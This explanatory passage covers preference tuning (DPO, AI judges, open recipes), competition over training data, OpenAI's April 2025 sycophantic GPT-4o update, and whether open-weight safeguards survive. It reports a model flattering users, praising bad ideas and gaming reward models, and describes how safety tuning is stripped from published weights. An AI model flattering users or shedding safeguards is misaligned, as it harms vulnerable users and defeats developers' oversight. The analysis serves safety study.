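Lambert describes two uses of the list. In the supervised stage, the model answers a request, receives a principle, such as a question about whether the answer encourages violence, and revises its answer. For example, if a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, the model might first explain how to hide monitoring software, then leave the instructions out when it revises. After several rounds with different principles, the developer trains the model on the final version. In the preference stage, a model reads a request, some principles and two answers labelled A and B, and chooses between the answers. Early versions checked whether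 the model gave a higher probability to the letter A or the letter B. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged.

This saved most developers little money until they had a competent AI judge. Lambert dates reliable AI judging to models of GPT-4's class, and says that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were not good enough. In 2023, then, an open developer who wanted good, cheap ratings usually had to buy them from OpenAI. Human ratings are noisy, but their errors tend to differ from one another. An AI judge is more consistent, so its biases, such as a preference for its own answers, can affect the whole dataset.

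### Direct preference optimization

Even with cheap ratings, developers had a difficult training job. Classic RLHF needs a separate reward model, a steady supply of new answers from the model being trained, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers could skip all three.

Their derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. The best possible model for that objective, π*, is

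π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_start(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total one. Calculating it is impractical, because a language model can write an astronomical number of different answers. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

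So the change in an answer's probability reveals its reward, apart from a term that depends only on the request. The formula for a rater's choice uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request. The awkward term is the same for both answers and cancels:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β log[π*(B|x) / π_start(B|x)] − β log[π*(A|x) / π_start(A|x)]).

The reward no longer appears. The developer can replace π* with the model in training, π, and adjust it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. Writing y_w for the winning answer and y_l for the losing one, the loss to minimise is

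L(π) = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_start(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_start(y_l|x)])],

where the average E runs over the recorded comparisons.

In the spying example, the refusal B started at 20% and the instructions A at 80%. Before training, π equals π_start, so both logarithms are zero, the formula gives even odds and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training brings B to 83.4% and A to 16.6%, with β = 1. B's probability is now 4.17 times its starting value, and A's is 0.21 times its starting value. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 3, the same lead that previously had to come from a reward model, and the loss has fallen to about 0.05.

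Each training step in direct preference optimization makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that the method worked at least as well as standard RLHF for controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions.

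The method reduces computing and engineering costs, but it still needs comparisons and doesn't change the price of a rating. It also learns from a fixed set of answers, so it lacks the fresh ones Meta paid for unless the developer keeps collecting them.

### From Zephyr to a recipe without raters

For several months nobody built a notable model this way. Lambert says the breakthrough came in late 2023, when developers found that the method needed a lower learning rate (smaller training steps). The first successes included Hugging Face's Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI ratings, led to this wave of models. In his 2022 post Lambert hoped volunteers would supply the missing human data, but AI ratings were a quicker substitute.

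The results were easy to overstate. Lambert describes a run of papers in which small models appeared to beat GPT-4 on chat tests graded by an AI but, he says, did not hold up in real use. Alibaba's team noticed that direct preference optimization raised its first Qwen models' scores with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores. Cheap feedback let open developers copy a leading chatbot's style well before they could match its abilities.

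Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in late 2024, was a more serious attempt to match the closed laboratories' tuning. Ai2 made its preference data by having a pool of 22 models write answers and GPT-4o judge them, according to slides from the RLHF Book course. It later applied the recipe to a model with 405 billion parameters, which it calls the first use of a fully open post-training recipe at the largest scale (Ai2, 2025).

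The same slides describe a recipe that uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, and labels the bigger model's answer as better. The idea, known as delta learning, is that both answers can be mediocre as long as the pair shows a direction of improvement. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 used delta learning in the preference stage of its next main model. If a model's size can replace a rater's opinion, the price of ratings is unlikely to keep a competitor out of this part of the work.

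### DeepSeek-R1's $294,000

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. The published cost of its tuning, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is $294,000. That covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

- $202,000 for R1-Zero, a preliminary model trained by reinforcement learning alone
- $10,000 for creating supervised examples
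- $82,000 for training R1 itself

The biggest omission is the base model, DeepSeek-V3. *LLMs4All* (2025) gives an estimate of $5.6 million for training it, so the tuning cost about 5% as much. The $294,000 also leaves out staff, experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, and the human annotators who rewrote samples of model reasoning in a more natural style and checked the machine-written examples that followed. DeepSeek also reused some of V3's supervised data. A newcomer with $294,000 could not have made R1 from scratch, but it might have been able to pay for the final computing if someone else had published the base model, as DeepSeek did.

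Human preference ratings played a small part in R1's training. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, had V3 judge each pair four times, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training led the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. GPT-4 Turbo graded the test, so the gain shows that training on AI ratings can raise scores given by another AI, but it is weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers.

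The safety data was also modest, with 106,000 prompts whose answers were labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek rated the resulting model's safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and better with an outside system to control risks. This is the developer's own assessment, but it gives little support to the idea that safer behaviour requires a budget like Meta's.

### One budget, two kinds of rater

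To collect as many comparisons as Meta did for Llama 2 at 2026 prices, a developer would pay about $1 to more than $10 per human comparison, or less than one cent per AI comparison, according to Lambert. For comparison, pretraining Llama 2's largest model took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an April 2026 rental price of $2.49 an hour for the newer H100. At that price, the pretraining run would cost $4.28 million.

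| Rater | Price per comparison | Cost of 1,418,091 comparisons | Share of the pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, low price | $1 | $1.42 million | 33% |
| People, high price | $10 | $14.2 million | 331% |
| AI model, upper limit | $0.01 | $14,200 | 0.3% |

The H100 price is too high for A100 hours. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* also cites an open project, DeepScaleR, that spent about $4,500 on 3,800 A100 hours, or $1.18 an hour. At that rate, pretraining would cost about $2 million, and every share in the table would roughly double. The prices per comparison also exclude the cost of writing prompts and generating the answers.

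Most developers need far fewer comparisons. Olmo 3's recipe uses about 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Having people judge that many would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million, close to the range Lambert reported in 2022. Having an AI judge them would cost less than $1,500. Human ratings are still expensive, but a developer can now build a respectable assistant without buying any.

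Other parts of tuning have become expensive. Ai2 improved its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model by running reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which is about 113,000 chip-hours, or $281,000 at the H100 price. Lambert estimates that working out a recipe can take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final runs, and Ai2 ran thousands of experiments and evaluations before settling on Tülu 3. A large company can absorb that cost more easily than a small one. But unlike a private stock of ratings, a published recipe can spare other developers much of the expense.

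### The open recipes of 2026

Developers reuse these recipes. *Alignment Pretraining* followed Olmo 3's supervised and preference stages in its experiments. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026) starts from the public base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and tunes it in eight stages using public and synthetic data, with no newly commissioned human annotation. The resulting model beats Zhipu's own tuned version on every reported benchmark except one for creative writing.

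This is good evidence that outsiders can equal a well-funded developer's tuning when they start from the same base model. It doesn't show that they can match the best closed models of 2026, which have different bases. The exception may be due to a lack of human taste, since no program can check whether a story is good, but one benchmark is too little to prove this.

The newest fully open release is *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which a Swiss initiative published in October. It includes the supervised examples, the pool of annotated answers, the preference pairs, the code and a copy of the model after each tuning stage. Such openness also has a safety benefit. Ai2 has published the individual winning and losing answers behind Olmo 3, and the interpretability company Goodfire used such material to investigate what a preference dataset teaches a model.

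Not everyone can afford to run an open recipe. *Rufus-Air* is for teams with "tens of nodes", where a node is a server that typically holds eight chips. Twenty nodes would rent for about $9,600 a day at the H100 price. *Puro-2B* (2026), a project to train a small model on consumer graphics cards for at most $5,090, notes more generally that small groups may be unable to rerun a pipeline even with every detail of it.

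The price of an AI rating also doesn't reflect the buyer's dependence on the developer of the model behind it. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* says that Ai2's main tuning recipes distil from leading models, both open and closed. The developers of such models can raise prices, change their terms or accuse rivals of copying, as several did in 2026. Capable open-weight models reduce this risk because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

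### Where a data advantage could remain

User interactions are the most plausible remaining advantage for incumbents. A company with a popular chatbot can show people two answers and record which one they choose, at almost no cost per choice. The answers come from its current models, so the company gets the kind of fresh data that Meta had to pay for. It also sees when users ask for another attempt or give up. Leading developers mostly keep secret how much they train on such signals. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 showed that training on user approval can be harmful.

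Open developers have partial substitutes. Olmo 3's supervised data includes 302,406 examples from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. That addresses Lambert's 2023 complaint that realistic prompts were scarce, but a public archive doesn't show a developer how people react to its own latest model. A newer company with a successful product can collect those reactions, even if it has no base model of its own. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, for example.

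AI now writes better training answers than most people do, according to Lambert, so developers increasingly pay people for difficult prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Customers have to book experts in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. A small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and a team that hasn't already built its training and testing systems may waste most of it. Standard contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. All this favours large, experienced customers, but nobody has publicly measured how much better a model gets when experts replace AI judges. The best evidence that human data still helps the leading laboratories is that they keep paying for it.

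Developers are also putting money into training environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks where a program can grade what a model does. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reasoning depended on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. DeepSeek got some of its questions cheaply. It collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites and, since the official tests were not public, had an earlier model write programs to generate new ones. It did much less reinforcement learning on ordinary software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. Realistic environments for office work or large software projects are probably harder still to build. Developers rarely disclose what they pay for them, so it is unclear whether the cost is a serious obstacle to newcomers or a minor one.

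### Is data a barrier to entry at all?

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have both examined how data affects competition between AI developers. Two of the FTC's critics, Alden Abbott and Satya Marar, say the agency worries that a few firms with large stores of user and proprietary data could gain a lead that rivals could not overcome, then deny them the data and charge higher prices. As public data runs short, firms that can draw on data from users of their other services would gain the most.

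Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), reject this. Writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, they argue that developers can buy, license or collect the data they need, and they cite the CMA's own reports on the range of open and commercial sources. They add that synthetic data reduces the need for real data, and that having the right kind of data matters more than having a lot of it. As evidence of competition, they note that GPT-4 had a large lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 seventeen other laboratories or competing teams had produced models that surpassed it.

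Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar treat the price of data as an ordinary capital cost. They count an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than a policy meant to remove it would. By that definition, a newcomer could fail because it couldn't afford $1 million in ratings without having faced a barrier. That may be a sensible test for when an antitrust authority should step in, but it doesn't show whether the cost makes incumbents harder to challenge.

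The history of preference data mostly supports them on the factual question. The scarcity that Lambert described in 2022 was real, and cheaper methods got around much of it within about two years without any order to share data. Their examples of independent entrants are less reassuring, because they include Cohere, Mistral and Anthropic, which had raised between $435 million and $5 billion by March 2024, enough to buy Meta's ratings many times over.

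Their point about the right kind of data could also help the FTC's case. Anyone can now generate a million ordinary comparisons, but only the company that runs a new model can collect the reactions of its millions of users, and it has no obvious reason to sell that data to a rival.

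## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, directly on users' approval, a kind of data that few competitors can collect. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and urged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them.

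### From training to withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

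OpenAI called this an early assessment, and did not give the weights of the signals or results for a version trained without the thumbs data. Employees were blunter in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. They said the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The thumbs data is therefore the most likely main cause, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

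OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and none measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users. According to four employees, these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

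Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the channel was part of the general discussions about sycophancy that OpenAI acknowledges. In either case, the company chose its users' approval over its testers' impressions.

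The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

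That version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The worst behaviour lasted a few days, but a milder form remained the default for months.

### How a slight preference for flattery grows

Suppose a user presents a weak business plan. The candid answer explains its weaknesses, and the flattering answer praises it. Before tuning, the model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time. Raters choose the flattering answer in 55% of comparisons.

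A slight preference among raters can lead a model to flatter most of the time if training only weakly penalizes drift from the starting model. If raters choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, the standard formula for their choices gives it a score log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than the alternative. Optimal training then multiplies the starting odds of flattery by e^(0.20/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. If the model starts out flattering 20% of the time, the rate rises to 23% with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.1, and 93% with β = 0.05.

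A second reward signal can prevent this, as long as it carries enough weight. Say the primary signal favours the candid answer by 0.20 and the thumbs signal favours the flattering one by 0.20, with β = 0.1:

| Share of the reward from the thumbs signal | Probability of the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Half | 20% |
| Three quarters | 41% |
| All | 65% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a check on sycophancy can fail without anyone removing it.

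Real reward models often favour agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

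They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more replies to choose from, the results became more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. Optimization amplifies whatever bias the ratings contain, so ratings that favored candor would make a model more candid.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asks the question rates the answer. A hired rater has no stake in a stranger's business plan and may notice its flaws, while the plan's author probably believes in it already. Nobody has tested this properly, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down data comes from users rating answers to their own questions. If the conjecture is right, the data that is hardest for a newcomer to obtain is also the most likely to make a model flatter users.

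They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than it was before tuning. In the business example, the penalty would be 0.20. A developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement, and would need to know that the belief is false. Knowing this is easier for a trivia question than for a business plan or a quarrel.

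### Did users prefer the sycophantic version?

Other companies' models were also sycophantic, and so was GPT-4o before the April update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models, including seven open-weight ones and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They used 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors had asked whether they were in the wrong, and where the top comment said they were. On average, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. Several of the models came from developers with far smaller audiences than ChatGPT's, so a developer can produce a sycophantic model without having hundreds of millions of users.

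Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to side either with or against the participant. People whose chatbot sided with them rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The final version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in Science, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

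The experiment probably overstates how much people prefer flattery to good advice. The researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". That is harsh, and a more tactful chatbot might have done much better against the flattering one. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants who came away feeling justified may have been right. The results are still good evidence that people can prefer a chatbot that makes them less inclined to see the other side.

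OpenAI's A/B test is more direct evidence about the April update because it recorded what real users did, though the company has not said how large the effect was. The complaints after the launch do not necessarily contradict the test, since people who complain in public are not typical users, and praise that is pleasant in one answer can become irritating when repeated. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

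OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if users grew tired of flattery, but not if they came to depend on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This suggests that a company shouldn't take frequent use as a sign that its users are doing well. The study doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may use chatbots more.

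### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early, but it did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

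The next major model, GPT-5, became the default in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks, and alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves.

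Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". It had reversed an earlier decision to remove GPT-4o, but Fortune (2026) reported amid new protests that the model would be retired for good on 13 February 2026. By then 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it daily, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. This group is small and self-selected, so its loyalty is weak evidence about the average user, but it may include many of the people to whom a change of model matters most.

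### The lawsuits

Several families and former users have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court brought 12 of these suits together in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The plaintiffs in the original eight suits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, and list "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among the features responsible. Five of the eight are wrongful-death claims, two of them over boys aged 16 and 17, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

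The coordination order did not decide whether these allegations are true. In August a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general also sued. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, so courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

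The suits cover much more than the four days in April. If the plaintiffs are right, the harm came from GPT-4o's general design and from weak safeguards in long conversations, and withdrawing one update could not have fixed either. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, the equivalent of 560,000 people. Without a comparison with people who don't use ChatGPT, that figure can't show how many cases the chatbot caused or made worse.

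### What the approval data was worth

The April version can't have earned OpenAI much, because it lasted only a few days and embarrassed the company. The milder March version may have been more profitable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 700 million by August, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the updates of early 2025 increased usage. But new abilities and publicity also attract users, and nobody has published a figure for how much of the growth came from flattery.

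Flattery would also be a poor source of lasting advantage, because any competitor can copy it. Cheng and colleagues made a chatbot sycophantic just by instructing it to approve of what users had done. Any lead that thumbs data gives an incumbent must come from the other information in it, such as which explanations confuse people or which code fails to run. The April update is not evidence against that kind of lead, but it does show that a company can have more feedback than almost anyone else and still misread it.

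The checks that might have prevented the mistake were comparatively cheap, and a small developer could afford them. A few experienced testers noticed that something was wrong, and a modest set of test questions could have confirmed it. But OpenAI had no rule that such warnings could outweigh good user metrics.

Central control helped OpenAI correct the error, since it could replace the model for everyone in about a day. This only partly supports the safety argument for closed models, because the same control had let OpenAI switch hundreds of millions of people to the faulty version in two days. Someone running a downloaded model gets an update only if they choose to install it.

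More competition would not necessarily have made ChatGPT safer either. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

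## OpenAI's gpt-oss and tests of Chinese models: whether safeguards survive publication

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o just over three months earlier, but it cannot withdraw weights once they are published. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety tuning at low cost. A 2026 pilot test by the group Tech Against Terrorism included some open-weight models modified in this way, and the journal CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that they had almost no guardrails left.

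The case for keeping models closed also depends on how much misuse a developer can prevent by withholding the weights, and on the marginal risk of a model without safeguards.

### Which safeguards end with publication

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, covers five practices that developers use against the worst kinds of misuse, such as biological attacks. Safety tuning is part of post-training, which is only one of the five. Publishing the weights affects each of them differently:

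| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | Limits what the model knows | Still limits what the model knows |
| Post-training, including safety tuning | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Lasts until someone removes it |
| Monitoring of requests and answers | Can reveal abuse | Stops, unless whoever runs the copy adds it |
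| Control over who has access | Lets the developer ban abusers | Stops |
| Testing before release | Guides a release that the developer can reverse | Guides a release that nobody can reverse |

Users of a closed model can't easily tell which of these safeguards is protecting them. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its launch in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every time. OpenAI corrected the model after SecureBio reported the problem. If OpenAI had published the early weights instead, the public would have received a model with very little safety tuning against this danger.

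A company can also adjust a hosted model after launch, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio repeated the same biology questions over several weeks. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57%. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic loosened a safeguard that had been blocking legitimate work.

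### What OpenAI found when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models usually estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. This measure is of little use when attackers can change the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone deliberately retrained it for harm.

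The researchers, all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker who had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using the larger gpt-oss model. They produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities, and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They released none of these versions.

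The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, finding errors in experimental procedures, and answering questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The comparison models were three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and one closed model, a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known threat.

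The version of gpt-oss trained for biology beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a margin too small to be meaningful. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to publish.

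Testing only the published version can mislead. That version scored zero on the questions about creating a threat because it always refused, while the retrained version scored higher than the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still fell well short of experts at debugging laboratory procedures, so its score on written questions did not mean it could replace a trained biologist.

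Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 in hacking contests or on simulated computer networks. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. The published gpt-oss never refused a request in these tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but did not significantly advance them, and that its hacking abilities were well below the High level. They say these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. They also gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to how the model differed from existing technology, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

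OpenAI was studying its own product, though outside groups including SecureBio and the evaluator METR gave feedback. The team strengthened gpt-oss but left the Chinese models as they were, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models and exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But the training data was fairly small, the tools were simple and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a determined attacker might have achieved more. The yardstick, o3, was also rather lenient. OpenAI had already begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, so although gpt-oss was slightly worse than o3, it was not very far behind a system that OpenAI handled as dangerous.

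Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk alone. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, and the best open model scores 70. Four developers then publish models in turn, each three points better than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but the fourth model scores 82. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

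### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

OpenAI had also tried a safeguard that doesn't depend on refusals, roughly halving the data from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. This had no substantial effect, and the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered training data much more thoroughly. Filtering aims to stop a model from learning dangerous answers by removing the relevant documents before training begins, whereas safety tuning changes how likely the model is to give answers it can already write.

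The researchers, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built their filter in two stages. The first stage searches each document for terms on a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Over 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest go to a small classifier, which is meant to separate dangerous material from the many harmless texts that mention pathogens. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set.

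They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46% on this set, so they dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answers alone. They also added a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder test, without losing general knowledge.

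The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). O'Brien and colleagues write that other techniques for making open models tamper-resistant consistently fail within several hundred steps, and often much sooner. Some of those safeguards broke down after training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could weaken them by accident. Training on encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

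Filtering has a serious gap, however, because the filtered models easily used a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, could block this. But no defence in the study held when an attacker combined retraining with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can look up the passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. That argument is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because a 2026 agent can find and compare dozens of papers for someone who wouldn't understand any of them.

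The models were also small. The team stopped training them once the unfiltered one could answer half of the biology questions, and a much larger model might work out the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data. Filtering is also better suited to blocking pathogen recipes, which depend on specialized facts found in a limited number of documents, than hacking, which depends on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, or threatening letters, which require no special knowledge.

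Filtering costs little, which is encouraging on the question of entrenchment. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. At the H100 rental price of $2.49 an hour used earlier, the run would cost about $7,200. If the results carry over to large models, a developer could publish its weights with one lasting safeguard without needing a large company's budget. But only a developer that does its own pretraining can use the method. A small company that tunes someone else's base model inherits whatever filtering that developer did, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading developers who mentioned such filtering gave no precise details of it.

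### Was safety tuning ever a defence against experts?

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that safety tuning has not failed just because attackers can remove it. They count RLHF as part of model alignment. Their argument, made when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, depends on who is trying to get the harmful answer.

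Most users mean no harm, but GPT-3 could respond to the innocent opening "Two Muslims walked into a" with an offensive stereotype, which made it unfit for a consumer product. RLHF largely solved this problem. Other users might misbehave casually, such as a teenager who wants dozens of abusive messages to send to a classmate. Narayanan and colleagues think safety tuning helps here too, since such people use finished products and won't bother to modify a model. The product's company can also scan for known jailbreaks and block accounts.

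Safety tuning does little against anyone more determined. A government can train its own model, and a scammer or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to remove the safety tuning from an open one. The open models already available are good enough for fraud and disinformation, so withholding the next model wouldn't deprive these attackers of the tools they need. Narayanan and colleagues would rather protect the attackers' targets, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before criminals do.

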